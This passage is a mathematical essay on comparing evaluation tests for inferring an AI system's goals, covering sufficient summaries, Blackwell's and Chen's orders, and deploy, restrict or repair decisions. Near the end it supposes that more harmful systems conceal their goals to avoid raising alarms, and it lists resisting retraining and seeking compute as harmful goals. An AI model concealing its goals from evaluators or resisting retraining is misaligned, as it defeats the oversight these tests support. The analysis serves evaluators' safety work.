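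De Heide proves, for finite tables, that a summary preserves the best expected payoff in every decision problem if and only if it is sufficient. The proof uses the same separating hyperplane as the proof of Blackwell's theorem. In *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) prove a version that also covers continuous data and construct a statistical test of whether a given summary has this property. The test uses a sample of cases in which both the data and the state are known, and checks whether the two are independent given the summary. Applying the test to AI goals would require a sample of systems whose goals the evaluators already knew.

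### The test for a single decision

People who commission a test often have one decision in mind. For a fixed decision problem with prior π and payoffs u, define the weighted payoff of action A at signal x as

V(A, x) = Σₛ π(s) F(x|s) u(A, s)

V is the overall probability of x times the expected payoff of A after x, so the best action after x is the one with the largest V. The value of the full data is the sum of these largest values over all signals. Someone who has only the summary must use the same action for every signal in a group that shares a summary value. To find the value of the summary, we therefore add up each action's V over the signals in each group, then pick the action with the largest total for that group.

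A summary is as useful for a decision as the full evidence if and only if, for each value of the summary, the same action is optimal after every signal that produces that value. Signals with probability zero can be ignored.

To prove this, take one summary value t, and let A* be the best action for someone who knows only t. The loss at t is

Σₓ [max over A of V(A, x) − V(A*, x)], summed over the signals x merged into t

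No term can be negative, because A* cannot do better at x than the best action at x. So the sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means A* is optimal after every signal in the group. Conversely, if some action is optimal after every signal in the group, choosing it makes every term zero, and A* does at least as well, so its loss is also zero. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each summary value. None of these is negative, so the total is zero only if each is zero.

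Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, proves that the same test works for continuous data, where the condition has to hold only for almost every summary value and almost every signal that produces it.

The recommended action is therefore a sufficient summary for its own decision. If a report gives only an optimal action for the signal received, all the signals that lead to the same report share that optimal action, so the report passes the test. If each signal has only one optimal action, this is also the shortest report that passes, because merging two recommendations would merge signals with different optimal actions.

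If deploying and restricting are both optimal after some signal, an evaluator can give either recommendation for that signal, so there may be more than one shortest report. Several signals can share a recommendation only if one action is optimal after all of them, and checking the signals in pairs is not enough to establish this. Suppose that the optimal actions are A and B after one signal, B and C after another, and A and C after a third. Any two of these signals have an optimal action in common, but no action is optimal after all three. If one action is optimal after every signal, a blank report is sufficient and the test has no value for the decision.

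### The alarm summary in two decisions

The table below gives the weighted payoffs in the constructed example, with a prior of 1/3 on each state. The last column is the sum of the columns for b and c.

| Action (constructed example) | a | b | c | Alarm (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.600 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Restrict | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.467 |
| Repair for state 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
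| Repair for state 2 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.400 | 0.467 |

Only the first two rows matter for the deploy-or-restrict decision. Deploying is best after a ("quiet" in the summary), and restricting is best after both b and c ("alarm" in the summary), so the alarm summary passes the test. Its value is 0.600 + 0.467 = 16/15, the same as the full record's value of 0.600 + 0.233 + 0.233.

In the repair decision, the best action after b is the repair for state 1 and the best action after c is the repair for state 2, so no action is optimal after both. With the full record, the value is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 7/5. With only the summary, restricting and the two repairs are tied after an alarm, and the value is still 16/15. The loss is 1/3, nearly half of the 11/15 that the full record adds over having no test.

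With this prior, the alarm summary is also enough for many decisions besides deploy-or-restrict. If each action has the same payoff in both harmful states, its expected payoff depends on the evidence only through the probability of state 0, which is 1/15 after either b or c. A developer and a regulator who disagree about how much harm a bad deployment would do can therefore both rely on the summary, as long as they share this prior and neither cares which harmful goal the system has.

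Machine learning has a similar notion of sufficiency for a family of decisions. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) defines statistics of a distribution as sufficient for a family of loss functions if they determine a near-optimal action for every loss in the family. For example, the first four moments of a number's distribution are enough to choose a prediction of the number, whether the loss is the squared error or the fourth power of the error. Evaluators with a definite list of decisions can instead report the recommended action for each, which is simpler.

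A monitor trained only to give a verdict may lose information that other decisions need. Sevetlidis trained neural networks on noisy observations of two hidden variables. One had two values and determined which of two labels was more likely, and the other had five values and determined how much more likely it was. Some networks learned only to pick the more likely label. In those with a narrow internal layer, a probe of that layer identified the two-valued variable perfectly but the five-valued one only 20% of the time, the same as guessing. A probe for the exact combination of the two variables was right 21% of the time, compared with 48% for narrow networks trained to predict the probability of the label. With a wider layer, networks trained only to pick the label kept more information than that task required, and the probe for the combination was right 37% of the time.

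Sevetlidis cautions that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent. Even so, evaluators would be unwise to assume that they can later use a monitor built for deploy-or-restrict decisions to work out what to repair.

### Why the prior matters as much as the payoffs

Now suppose that the decision maker is fairly confident in the system and considers state 2 very unlikely, with a prior of (0.8, 0.19, 0.01). The test and the payoffs are unchanged. The weighted payoffs for the deploy-or-restrict decision become:

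| Action (constructed example) | a | b | c | Alarm (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1.440 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| Restrict | 0.060 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.140 |

Results b and c now call for different actions. After b, the probability of state 0 is about 26%, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so restricting is better. After c, it is about 62%, so deploying is better. Result c is typical of state 2, but state 2 is so unlikely to begin with that c comes from state 0 more often than not.

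Someone who hears only "alarm" assigns a probability of about 36% to state 0 and also deploys. Since they deploy whichever summary they hear, they get a value of 1.600, the same as with no test. The full record gives 1.440 + 0.115 + 0.080 = 1.635, so relying on the summary loses only 0.035, but that is the test's entire value to this decision maker.

We can work out which priors cause this problem. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the prior probabilities of the three states. Restricting is at least as good as deploying after b if 6p₁ + p₂ ≥ p₀, and after c if p₁ + 6p₂ ≥ p₀. If p₀ is at most 1/2, restricting is optimal after either result, however the rest is divided between the harmful goals. If p₀ is at least 6/7, deploying is optimal after either result. In both ranges the alarm summary loses nothing. Between them, it still loses nothing if the two harmful goals are equally likely, but an unequal division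 can make different actions optimal after b and c.

The division matters even though the payoffs of deploying and restricting are the same in both harmful states. An argument from De Heide helps explain why. Changing the prior has the same effect on the weighted payoffs as keeping the old prior and multiplying the payoffs in each state by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Moving from equal priors to (0.8, 0.19, 0.01) therefore amounts to multiplying the payoffs in the three states by 2.4, 0.57 and 0.03. Restricting the system is then worth 19 times as much in state 1 as in state 2, so the payoffs in the two harmful states are no longer the same. The same argument shows why a summary that loses nothing for every set of payoffs at one prior, with no probability equal to zero, loses nothing at any other prior.

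This limits how useful a recommendation is to anyone other than the evaluator. An evaluator with equal priors would recommend restriction after either b or c. A reader with the prior (0.8, 0.19, 0.01) who sees only that recommendation, and knows how the evaluator reached it, will deploy the system anyway. If the result was b, the same reader would have restricted the system after seeing the record.

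### Single decisions that need a sufficient statistic

Some decisions require an ordinary sufficient statistic. Suppose the evaluators must publish a probability for each of the three goals, under a scoring rule that makes the true posterior the only optimal report. Two signals then recommend the same action only if they give the same posterior. When every goal has positive prior probability, this happens only if the signals' columns in the table are proportional, which is the condition for merging them in an ordinary sufficient statistic. In the constructed example with equal priors, if the penalty is the sum of squared errors in the three probabilities, merging b and c increases the expected penalty by 1/9.

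A theorem of R. R. Bahadur covers a broad class of such decisions without using a prior. The decision rules that use only a given summary of the data are essentially complete if, for any rule based on the full data, one of them has an expected loss that is no higher in any state. If the summary is sufficient, the argument about shuffling the sequence of runs shows that these rules are essentially complete under mild conditions. Bahadur (1954), in *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions*, extended the case for using sufficient statistics to sequential experiments, in which the statistician decides along the way whether to continue. Bahadur (1955), in *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, proved the converse for decision problems with enough structure, including many estimation problems. In these problems, the rules based on a summary are essentially complete only if the summary is sufficient.

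Estimation is demanding because there are so many possible answers that a small difference in the evidence can change the best one. But Bahadur's standard is also stricter than decision-relative sufficiency, because it compares rules in each state separately instead of averaging over a prior. By this standard, the alarm summary fails even for the deploy-or-restrict decision. The rule "restrict only after b" deploys the system 95% of the time in state 0, where it has the intended goal, and only 40% of the time in state 1. To deploy as often in state 0, a rule based on the summary would have to deploy after at least half of all alarms, even if it also deployed after every quiet result. It would then deploy at least 65% of the time in state 1.

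### When only part of the unknown matters

A developer may want to know whether a system's goal is harmful without caring which harmful goal it is. Statisticians call an unknown that isn't of interest a nuisance parameter. A summary that kept all the information about the part of interest and dropped the rest would be useful, but statisticians have found such a summary hard to define.

Under one definition, proposed by Andrey Kolmogorov, a summary is sufficient for the part of interest if, for every prior, the posterior probabilities of that part depend on the data only through the summary. The alarm summary does not meet this definition when the part of interest is whether the goal is harmful. With equal priors, the probability of state 0 is 1/15 after both b and c, but with a prior of 1/2 on state 0 and 1/2 on state 1, it is 1/13 after b and 1/3 after c.

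Hajek, in *On Basic Concepts of Statistics*, a paper for the Fifth Berkeley Symposium in the 1960s, proved that every summary that meets Kolmogorov's definition is also sufficient for the whole unknown, so the definition adds nothing new. To see why, suppose a summary merges two signals whose columns are not proportional. Then the ratio of the signals' probabilities differs between some two states. If these states differ in the part of interest, a prior divided equally between them gives a different posterior for that part after each signal, so the summary fails the definition. If they do not, as with states 1 and 2, take a third state that differs from both in the part of interest. Its ratio must differ from at least one of theirs, and a prior divided equally between those two states has the same effect.

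The deploy-or-restrict decision depends on this kind of posterior. So when every result is possible in every state, as in the constructed example, a summary that loses nothing for this decision under every prior must be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

Hajek's own definition requires that the probabilities of the summary's values depend only on the part of interest. It also requires that the states that agree on the part of interest can be mixed into one representative distribution, so that the summary is sufficient in the ordinary sense for these representatives. The alarm summary meets both requirements. The probability of an alarm is 0.7 in both harmful states. Mixing those states in equal shares gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, so b accounts for half of all alarms in the mixture, as it does in state 0.

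A summary with this property is enough for a decision maker who prepares for the worst. Hajek assumes that the loss depends only on the part of interest, and judges a rule by its highest expected loss among the states that agree on that part. If the decision maker may also randomise between actions, then for any rule based on the full data, some rule based on the summary is at least as good. For example, the rule "restrict only after b" deploys the system with probability 0.95 in state 0, 0.4 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2. A rule that instead tosses a coin after any alarm deploys it with probabilities 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65. The probability of deploying a system with the intended goal stays the same, and the highest probability of deploying a harmful one falls from 0.9 to 0.65.

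So the alarm summary is enough for someone who won't put odds on which harmful goal a system might have. The extra detail in the record is useful only to someone who thinks one kind of harm is more likely than another, such as a person who is nearly sure it isn't state 2.

Hajek noticed a flaw in the definition while the paper was in proof. The full record contains everything the summary does, but it does not satisfy the definition, because the probabilities of b and c differ between the two harmful states. The corrected definition also accepts a summary that is sufficient for some finer division of the states.

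A stricter definition, which Hajek credits to Erich Lehmann, applies when the nuisance is a separate trait. Suppose AI systems differ in their goals and in how wordy they are. Suppose too that the number of sabotage attempts depends only on the goal and that, given this number, the rest of the transcript depends only on wordiness. The probability of a transcript is then the product of two factors, one that depends on the goal and one that depends on wordiness. If the prior treats the two traits as independent, the wordiness factor cancels from the posterior of the goal, and an evaluator needs only the number of attempts. But if wordy systems are more likely to have harmful goals, perhaps because of how developers train them, the rest of the transcript is also evidence about the goal.

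The statistician Debabrata Basu reviewed the competing definitions of partial sufficiency in the 1970s. *On the Relationship Between Partial Sufficiency, Invariance and Conditional Independence* notes that none of them has settled the matter. An evaluator with a definite prior and decision does not need one of these definitions, because the test for a single decision already accounts for the nuisance parameter.

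### Which distinctions the prior has to carry

A definite prior may be harder to supply. A developer might assign 80% probability to the intended goal but have no idea how to divide the other 20% between the harmful ones. Kudo's *On Partial Prior Information and the Property of Parametric Sufficiency*, also from the Fifth Berkeley Symposium, examines when a prior can leave out such distinctions.

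Kudo divides the states into groups and considers a decision maker who has a probability for each group but not for the states within it, and who judges a decision rule by its worst expected payoff in each group, averaged over the groups. If every state is its own group, this average is the usual expected payoff. If all the states are in one group, it is the worst expected payoff over all states, which is the minimax criterion. A grouping is sufficient if, for every full prior, the best result the decision maker can achieve with the group probabilities equals the best they could achieve with the full prior.

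Kudo proved that, for hypothesis tests in which every result is possible in every state, a grouping of states is sufficient essentially only when each result has the same probability in all the states in a group. The deploy-or-restrict decision is a test of this kind, except that one of its errors is worse than the other, which a change of prior can account for. With the alarm summary as evidence, the harmful states have identical rows, so the developer's 80% is the only prior information needed. The rows differ in the full record, so the developer also has to say something about how likely each harmful goal is.

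Suppose the prior is (0.8, 0.19, 0.01). A developer who has the full record but knows only the first probability, 0.8, and prepares for the worse of the two harmful goals can achieve at most 1.600. By Hajek's theorem, the difference between b and c does not help them. A developer who knows the full prior but has only the alarm summary also gets 1.600. Gaining the additional 0.035 requires both the full record and a view on how likely each harmful goal is.

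## Comparing tests for deploy-or-restrict decisions

Evaluators often have to choose between two separately designed tests, and Blackwell's order leaves most such pairs unranked. They could choose the test that provides more bits of information, or compare the tests only by how much they would improve the decisions they will inform. These two methods can give opposite rankings, and the test that provides more bits may be no help to a developer deciding whether to deploy or restrict a system.

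### Two tests and one decision

Liu compares two tests, P and Q, each with two possible results:

| State | P: result 1 | P: result 2 | Q: result 1 | Q: result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: intended goal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1: harmful goal | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2: other harmful goal | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

In the constructed deploy-or-restrict decision, P is worth 2/3, the same as no test. Result 1 of P has probability 1/2 in state 0. Its probabilities in the two harmful states are 1/5 and 4/5, which also average 1/2. Each result is therefore as likely from a system with a harmful goal as from one with the intended goal.

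Result 1 of test Q has an average probability of 17/30 in the harmful states, slightly above its probability of 1/2 in state 0. This result lowers the probability of state 0 to 15/49 (about 31%), so restricting is better. Result 2 raises it to 15/41 (about 37%), so deploying is better. The value of Q is (17/15 + 1)/3 = 32/45.

The constructed repair decision reverses the ranking. After result 1 of P, state 2 has probability 8/15 and the repair for it has an expected payoff of 16/15. Result 2 does the same for state 1. Q also points to one harmful goal or the other, but less clearly:

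| Constructed decision | No test | P | Q | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy or restrict | 2/3 | 2/3 | 32/45 | 4/3 |
| Repair | 2/3 | 16/15 | 8/9 | 2 |

Since each test is better for one of these decisions, neither is a garbling of the other.

Q's advantage in the deploy-or-restrict decision is small, about 7% of what certainty would add, but it doesn't depend on the exact tie between the two actions. Liu raises the payoff for deploying a system with the intended goal from 2 to 2 + ε. Q remains more valuable than P for any ε below 4/15, while P still adds nothing.

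Q's advantage depends on the relative odds of the harmful goals. With a prior of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), P is worth 23/30 (about 0.77) and Q is worth 61/90 (about 0.68). State 1 is now the more likely harmful goal, so P's ability to tell it from state 2 also helps tell harmful systems from good ones. An evaluator who recommends Q for deployment decisions is relying on a view about which harmful goals are likely.

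### Why the test with more bits can be worth less

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a test distinguishes one state from another. For true state i and alternative j, it is

KL(i, j) = Σₓ F(x|i) log₂ [F(x|i) / F(x|j)]

The logarithm is positive for results that favour i and negative for results that favour j. The divergence is its average over the results that a system in state i would produce. It usually changes if i and j swap places, so three states give six divergences. In bits per run, they are:

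| True state, alternative | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0, 2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1, 0 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 2, 0 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 1, 2 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| 2, 1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |

P is ahead of Q in every row, including the four that involve the intended goal. It is better at distinguishing state 0 from state 1 and from state 2. But the deploy-or-restrict decision requires distinguishing state 0 from an equal mixture of states 1 and 2. P cannot do this at all, because its divergence between the two is zero, while Q's is about 0.013 bits.

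Mutual information combines all the states into one figure, the average amount by which a test reduces the entropy of the state. That entropy is about 1.585 bits for three equally likely goals. P reduces it by 0.185 bits and Q by 0.058. All of P's 0.185 bits are about which harmful goal a system would have if it had one. Roughly 0.003 of Q's 0.058 bits are about whether the goal is harmful, which is the only information the deploy-or-restrict decision can use.

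A test's mutual information equals its value in one particular decision. Suppose a forecaster must publish a probability for each goal, and the payoff is the logarithm (base 2) of the probability given to the true one. The best forecast is then the posterior, and seeing a test's result raises the expected payoff by exactly the test's mutual information. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and they characterise all such measures. Choosing P because it provides more bits therefore means choosing the test that is better for this forecaster.

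Trying other priors would not make mutual information a reliable measure. Rauh and colleagues point out that one test can provide more mutual information than another under every prior and still be less useful for some decisions.

### Every decision with two actions

Before a developer knows the payoffs or the prior, it may already know that it will have to choose between deploying and restricting an AI. The developer would then benefit from knowing when one test is better than another for every decision with two actions.

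Let V(A, x) again be the weighted payoff of action A at result x, which is the probability of x times the expected payoff of A after x. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. With actions A and B, the value of a test is therefore

½ (U(A) + U(B)) + ½ Σₓ |V(A, x) − V(B, x)|

Here U(A) and U(B) are the expected payoffs of the actions under the prior. For any test, the weighted payoffs add up to these expectations over all results, so only the second term can differ between tests. In the constructed deploy-or-restrict decision, the first term is 2/3. For P, V is the same for both actions at each result, so the second term is zero. For Q, the differences in V between the actions are −2/45 and 2/45, so the second term is 2/45 and the total is 32/45.

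The difference V(A, x) − V(B, x) equals Σₛ c(s) F(x|s), where c(s) is the prior probability of state s times the advantage of A over B in that state. Since the payoffs can be anything, so can the weights c(s). A test F is therefore at least as good as a test G for every two-action decision exactly when

Σₓ |Σₛ c(s) F(x|s)| ≥ Σᵧ |Σₛ c(s) G(y|s)| for every choice of weights c

There is an equivalent geometric condition. Suppose the developer follows a rule h, restricting the system with probability h(x) after each result x. The developer then restricts a system in state s with probability Σₓ h(x) F(x|s). With three states, these probabilities are the coordinates of a point. The set of such points for all possible rules is the test's Lorenz zonoid, named after the curve economists use to describe income inequality.

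The zonoid shows the error rates a developer can achieve with the test. It always contains (0, 0, 0), for deploying regardless of the result, and (1, 1, 1), for restricting regardless. A useless test allows only the line between these two points, because every rule restricts equally often in every state. A test that reveals the goal allows the whole cube. P allows a parallelogram whose other two corners are (1/2, 1/5, 4/5) and (1/2, 4/5, 1/5). At every point in it, the first coordinate is the average of the other two, so no rule based on P can restrict harmful systems more often, on average, than good ones.

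Chen (2026) proves in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* that one test is at least as good as another for every two-action decision exactly when its Lorenz zonoid contains the other's. Bertschinger and Rauh had proved this for tests with finitely many results. If F's zonoid contains G's, then for any rule based on G, some rule based on F restricts equally often in each state and so has the same expected payoff in each. If instead some point of G's zonoid lies outside F's, a plane separates that point from F's zonoid, and the plane's coefficients give weights c for which G is worth more.

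The argument matches payoffs state by state, so it also applies to a developer who won't assign probabilities to the AI's possible goals and instead prepares for the worst case.

Chen gives another equivalent condition that fits goal evidence well. Dividing the goals into two groups and choosing weights within each group turns any test into a two-state test, whose rows are weighted averages of the original rows. Chen's order ranks F at least as high as G exactly when Blackwell's order does so for every division and choice of weights. If Liu's states are divided into {0} and {1, 2}, with equal weights on the harmful goals, both rows of P are (1/2, 1/2), while the rows of Q are (1/2, 1/2) and (17/30, 13/30). If they are divided into {0, 1} and {2}, with equal weights on states 0 and 1, the rows of P are further apart than those of Q. So Chen's order does not rank P and Q either.

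### Where Chen's order goes beyond Blackwell's

With two states, the two orders are the same. A posterior is then a single number, and the best achievable payoff is a convex function of it. For a finite set of actions, this function is a straight line plus a sum of hinges, functions that are zero up to some point and then rise linearly. Each hinge is the best achievable payoff in a two-action decision where one action's payoff is always zero. A test that is at least as good for each hinge is therefore at least as good for their sum.

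This construction can fail with three or more states, and Bertschinger and Rauh give a pair of tests as an example. The revealing test identifies the goal half the time and otherwise gives a blank result. The exclusion test always rules out one of the two goals the system doesn't have, each with probability 1/2.

| State | Revealing: "0" | "1" | "2" | Blank | Exclusion: "not 2" | "not 1" | "not 0" |
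|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The revealing test is at least as good for every two-action decision. Someone who uses the exclusion test and restricts only after "not 0" will restrict half the time in states 1 and 2, and never in state 0. Someone with the revealing test gets the same rates by restricting after "1" or "2" and deploying after "0" or a blank. The same method works for rules that restrict after only "not 1" or only "not 2". A rule that restricts after two of the results is one of these rules with restrict and deploy swapped, so making the same swap with the revealing test matches it. Randomised rules are mixtures of these rules, so they can be matched too.

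The exclusion test is nevertheless not a garbling of the revealing test. Someone trying to imitate it using only the revealing test's results would have to report something after a blank. They could not report "not 0", because a blank can occur in state 0 and the exclusion test never returns "not 0" in that state. The same reasoning rules out "not 1" and "not 2", which leaves nothing to report.

By Blackwell's theorem, some decision must then favour the exclusion test, and it needs at least three actions. Suppose there are three safeguards, each of which fails against exactly one goal. Using a safeguard pays 1 if it works and −5 if it fails. The exclusion test always identifies a goal that the system doesn't have, so the developer can use the safeguard that fails only against that goal, for a certain payoff of 1. With the revealing test, the payoff is 1 when it identifies the goal. After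 a blank, with the three goals equally likely, any safeguard has an expected payoff of (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1. The average is 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh's paper gives −2, which appears to be a slip.)

Chen extends the example to any number of goals. With ten goals, a test that identifies the goal one time in nine and otherwise gives no information is at least as good for every two-action decision as a test that always rules out one goal. Yet Blackwell's order would not rank the first test above the second even if the first identified the goal 999 times in 1,000. For a developer who is certain to face only two actions, Chen's ranking is more sensible than Blackwell's.

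However, Chen's order and Blackwell's agree when the less useful test has only two results, because a decision maker never needs more than two actions to get that test's full value. Bertschinger and Rauh state the general rule that a test with k results is a garbling of another test if the other test is at least as good for every decision with up to k actions. Replacing Blackwell's order with Chen's therefore never helps to establish that a test is better than a simple alarm, which has only two results.

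The orders also agree if the better test's columns are linearly independent. Each point in its zonoid then comes from only one rule h, so the rules that reproduce the other test's columns must add up to 1 after every result, and together they form a processing rule. The full record in the constructed example meets this condition. Liu's theorem gives a simple check for tests with as many results as states. If the posteriors of such a test are the corners of a triangle (or its equivalent in higher dimensions), the test is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when all the other test's posteriors lie inside it.

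Both posteriors of Q lie inside the triangle formed by the posteriors of the full record. For example, the posterior after result 1 of Q is a weighted average of the posteriors after a, b and c, with weights 22/49, 6/49 and 21/49. The full record is therefore at least as good as Q for every decision. For result 1 of P, the weights would have to be 1/2, −1/20 and 11/20. Because one weight is negative, that posterior lies just outside the triangle.

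P does better in the following constructed decision. Suppose restricting has a payoff of 0 in every state, and deploying has a payoff of 2 in state 0, −7 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. With the full record, deploying never has a positive expected payoff, so the record is worth 0. After result 1 of P, which occurs half the time, deploying has an expected payoff of 4/15, so P is worth 2/15. P is useful here because the developer mainly needs to rule out state 1.

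Developers often have intermediate options, such as deploying a system with limited access. Chen proves that the zonoid condition still applies if the actions can be ordered so that, whatever the probabilities of the goals, moving through the order never raises the expected payoff once it has fallen. Such a decision breaks down into two-action decisions between neighbouring actions. In a constructed example, limited access has a payoff of 1.5 in state 0 and 0.75 in either harmful state, and the payoffs of deploying and restricting are unchanged. Full deployment is then best when the probability of state 0 is above 60%, limited access when it is between 1/7 and 60%, and restriction when it is below 1/7.

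The repair decision does not have this structure. In any ordering of deployment and the two repairs, there are probabilities at which the first and last options are equally good and the middle one is worse.

### Goals ordered by harm

The classic alternative to Blackwell's order also compares tests on fewer decisions. In *Comparing Location Experiments*, Lehmann (1988) argued that requiring one test to be better for all decisions is too strong for a reasonable comparison, and proposed considering only monotone decisions, in which the states and actions each have a natural order. Later economists adapted his order to a slightly different class of decisions, which suits the choice of restrictions on an AI.

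When goals are ordered from least to most harmful and actions from mildest to strictest, a decision is monotone in this version if any stricter action that is better than a milder one for some goal is also better for every more harmful goal. The same must hold with "at least as good" in place of "better". The deploy-or-restrict decision is monotone as long as the intended goal comes first in the order.

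The test must also fit the order of the goals, which means satisfying the monotone likelihood ratio condition. The evaluators must be able to rank the results so that, for any two, the probability of the higher result divided by that of the lower one never falls as the goal becomes more harmful. A suspicion score meets this condition if every increase in the score shifts the odds towards the worse of any two goals.

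Lehmann's order uses percentiles to compare two tests that satisfy the condition and have continuous scores. For each goal, it matches every score on test F to the score on test G that has the same percentile among systems with that goal. F ranks at least as high as G if, for every score on F, the matching score on G never rises as the goal becomes more harmful.

To see why this makes F at least as useful, suppose a user of G acts more strictly as the score rises. If a user of F knew the system's goal, they could convert x to the matching score on G, take the action the G user would take, and get the same expected payoff whatever the goal. They don't know the goal, but for a given x, this rule is never stricter towards a more harmful goal than towards a less harmful one. In a monotone decision, one of the actions the rule prescribes at x therefore does at least as well as the rule for every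 goal, and the user can take that action without knowing the goal.

Suppose there are two possible goals, and the rule prescribes a strict action for the less harmful one and a mild action for the more harmful one. If the strict action is at least as good as the mild action for the more harmful goal, the user can take the strict action for both goals. If not, the strict action is no better than the mild action for the less harmful goal either, so the user can take the mild action for both. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) extends this argument to any number of goals by induction.

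Lehmann's approach resolves one of the awkward cases from Blackwell's 1951 paper. In that case, a strong test gives a positive result with probabilities (0, 1/2, 1) across three states, and a weak test does so with probabilities (0.49, 0.50, 0.52). The strong test did not outrank the weak one because of a bet on the middle state. That bet loses in both outer states, so it is not monotone and Lehmann's approach excludes it. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) gives a simple criterion for comparing a two-result test that satisfies the likelihood ratio condition with another test. For each pair of neighbouring states, every likelihood ratio of the other test must lie between those of the first test's two results. The strong test meets this criterion, so it is at least as good as the weak one for every monotone decision.

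P and Q remain unranked. In P, the probability of result 1 divided by that of result 2 is 1/4 in state 1, 1 in state 0 and 4 in state 2. In Q, it is 2/3, 1 and 11/4. Both tests satisfy the likelihood ratio condition if the states are ordered with the intended goal between the two harmful ones, but ordering them by harm puts the intended goal at one end. Di Tillio and colleagues describe the same problem for a firm that would profit most under a centrist parliament, since a poll that places voters from left to right puts the firm's best state in the middle. They prove that if a two-result test violates the likelihood ratio condition for the relevant order, the only tests it is better than for all the ordered decisions are its own garblings.

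Monotone decisions can favour either test. Suppose the states are ordered 0, 1, 2, and restricting a system instead of deploying it gains 2 in state 2 but loses 1 in each of the other states, because the goal in state 1 does little harm. With equal priors, P adds 0.30 to the expected payoff and Q adds 0.19. Q is better in the original deploy-or-restrict decision, which is also monotone.

The full record in the constructed example does not satisfy the condition under any order of the three goals. Comparing results a and b requires state 2 to be in the middle, but comparing a and c requires state 1 to be there. The record's alarm summary satisfies the condition, but only because it treats both harmful goals alike.

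Harmful goals may not fit on one scale, for two broader reasons. The first is that harm depends on the deployment. A system that seeks computing resources may be more dangerous in a data centre than one that resists retraining, but less dangerous on an isolated machine that its developers need to update. The second is that a single scale requires more harmful systems to look more suspicious, and they may be better at hiding. Suppose the chance of an alarm is 10% for the intended goal, 70% for a moderately harmful goal pursued clumsily, and 20% for a very harmful goal concealed well. An alarm is then stronger evidence for the moderately harmful goal than for the very harmful one, so the condition fails when goals are ordered by harm.

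Chen also considers the likelihood ratio condition too restrictive, and extends Lehmann's order to tests that don't satisfy it. One test is above another in Chen's zonoid order if and only if it is above the other in this extended order for every possible ranking of the states. Evaluators who can't agree on which goals are worse can therefore use the zonoid order, but they will be able to rank fewer tests.

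### Choosing the test after learning the decision

So far, the evaluators have had to commit to one test. If they can wait until they know whether the decision is about deployment or repair, they can run Q for deployment and P for repair. Wang asks when a set of tests is at least as valuable as some other test in every decision, if the decision maker can pick one test from the set after learning the payoffs and the prior.

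Wang proves that a choice between two tests is at least as valuable as a third test in every decision exactly when some lottery between the two ranks at least as high as the third in Blackwell's order. The lottery picks one of the two tests at random and reports which test was picked and its result. The odds must not depend on the system's goal and must be the same for every decision.

In Wang's example, there are three equally likely states. One test reveals whether the state is the first, and another reveals whether it is the third. The benchmark is to run one of these tests, chosen by a fair coin toss, and report which one was used. If the decision maker gets 1 for correctly reporting whether the state is the first, and 0 otherwise, the first test is worth 1 on average, the second 2/3, and the benchmark 5/6. If the question is whether the state is the third, the two tests swap values.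 For any decision problem, at least one of the two tests is as good as the benchmark, but which one depends on the problem.

If some lottery between the two tests is at least as good as the benchmark in every decision, then in every decision at least one of the tests is as good as the benchmark. The lottery's value is the weighted average of the two tests' values, so the better test is worth at least as much as the lottery, which is worth at least as much as the benchmark. For the converse, suppose that every lottery falls short of the benchmark in some decision. A separation argument then gives a finite, weighted bundle of decisions in which both tests fall short on average. Choosing one action for each decision in the bundle is itself a single decision, and in that decision neither test is as good as the benchmark.

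Waiting to learn which decision will arise before choosing between P and Q gains little. Suppose the deploy-or-restrict and repair decisions are equally likely. Committing to P gives an average of 13/15 (about 0.87), committing to Q gives 4/5, and choosing once the decision is known gives 8/9 (about 0.89). Running both tests gives about 0.91 if their results are independent given the goal. P is the better single test for the two decisions together, even though it is useless for one of them.

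Wang's result does not carry over to monotone decisions and Lehmann's order. In a counterexample with four ordered states, the better of two tests is at least as good as a benchmark in every monotone decision, but no single lottery is. Two of the decisions show why:

| Decision | Test 1 | Test 2 | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29/40 | 1/2 | 13/20 |
| Second | 0 | 9/40 | 3/20 |

A lottery must choose test 1 at least two thirds of the time to match the benchmark in the first decision, but at most one third of the time to match it in the second. The proof for unrestricted decisions fails here because a bundle of monotone decisions may not itself be a monotone decision with a single scale of actions. Wang recovers the result by requiring the same test to be used for every decision in a bundle, provided that the results of all the available tests fit on one common scale. In the counterexample,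 someone who must use the same test for both decisions averages at most 29/80 with the pair of tests, compared with 2/5 with the benchmark.

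## How much is lost when evidence is nearly sufficient

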